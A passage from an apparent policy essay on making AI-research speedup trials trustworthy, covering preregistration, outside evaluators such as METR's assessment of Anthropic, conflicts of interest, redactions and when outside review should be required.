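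Medical researchers limit such choices by *preregistration*, which means filing a dated plan before collecting data. For a speedup trial, the plan should include:

- the model version, and what the control group may use
- the list of work, the weights and the reasons for excluding tasks
- the main outcome, the time limit and the number of tasks
- the two conversion formulas, with a range for each exponent
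- the decision rule, and what the company will do if it crosses the threshold.

If the plan contains secrets, the company can file it with an outside body that confirms the date. The company should register every trial, including those it abandons, so that it can't drop an inconvenient one unnoticed. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad plan, however, because a company could register an unrepresentative set of tasks and follow its plan exactly.

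An outside evaluator could object to the tasks before the trial starts. When METR assessed Anthropic, it controlled the methods and conclusions. It took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But Anthropic controlled the evidence, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

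A trial would let an evaluator control more of the process. The evaluator could draw the tasks, keep the random assignments secret until each task starts, and receive the times directly from the logging software. This would make it hard for the company to change the data without the evaluator noticing. The evaluator would also need to see the whole backlog, which many companies would resist.

Anthropic's policy has useful rules for choosing reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have close personal relationships with its employees. They see a nearly unredacted report and can publish their disagreements. METR did so in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

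However, Anthropic requires a full outside review only if it has concluded that a model crosses the threshold and if the public report omits important information. A trial that underestimated the speedup could therefore also remove the requirement for an outside check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. It would be safer to require an outside check whenever the upper limit of the estimated speedup reaches the threshold.

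Companies have a reason to keep some evidence secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is weaker for a trial's result, because a ratio of task times reveals little about how a company trains its models. A company could publish the overall speedup with its uncertainty interval, the number of tasks in each condition, the dropouts and any departures from the plan. Speedups for individual phases of research might help competitors more. If the company withholds them, the evaluator should state publicly whether those results would change the conclusion about the threshold.
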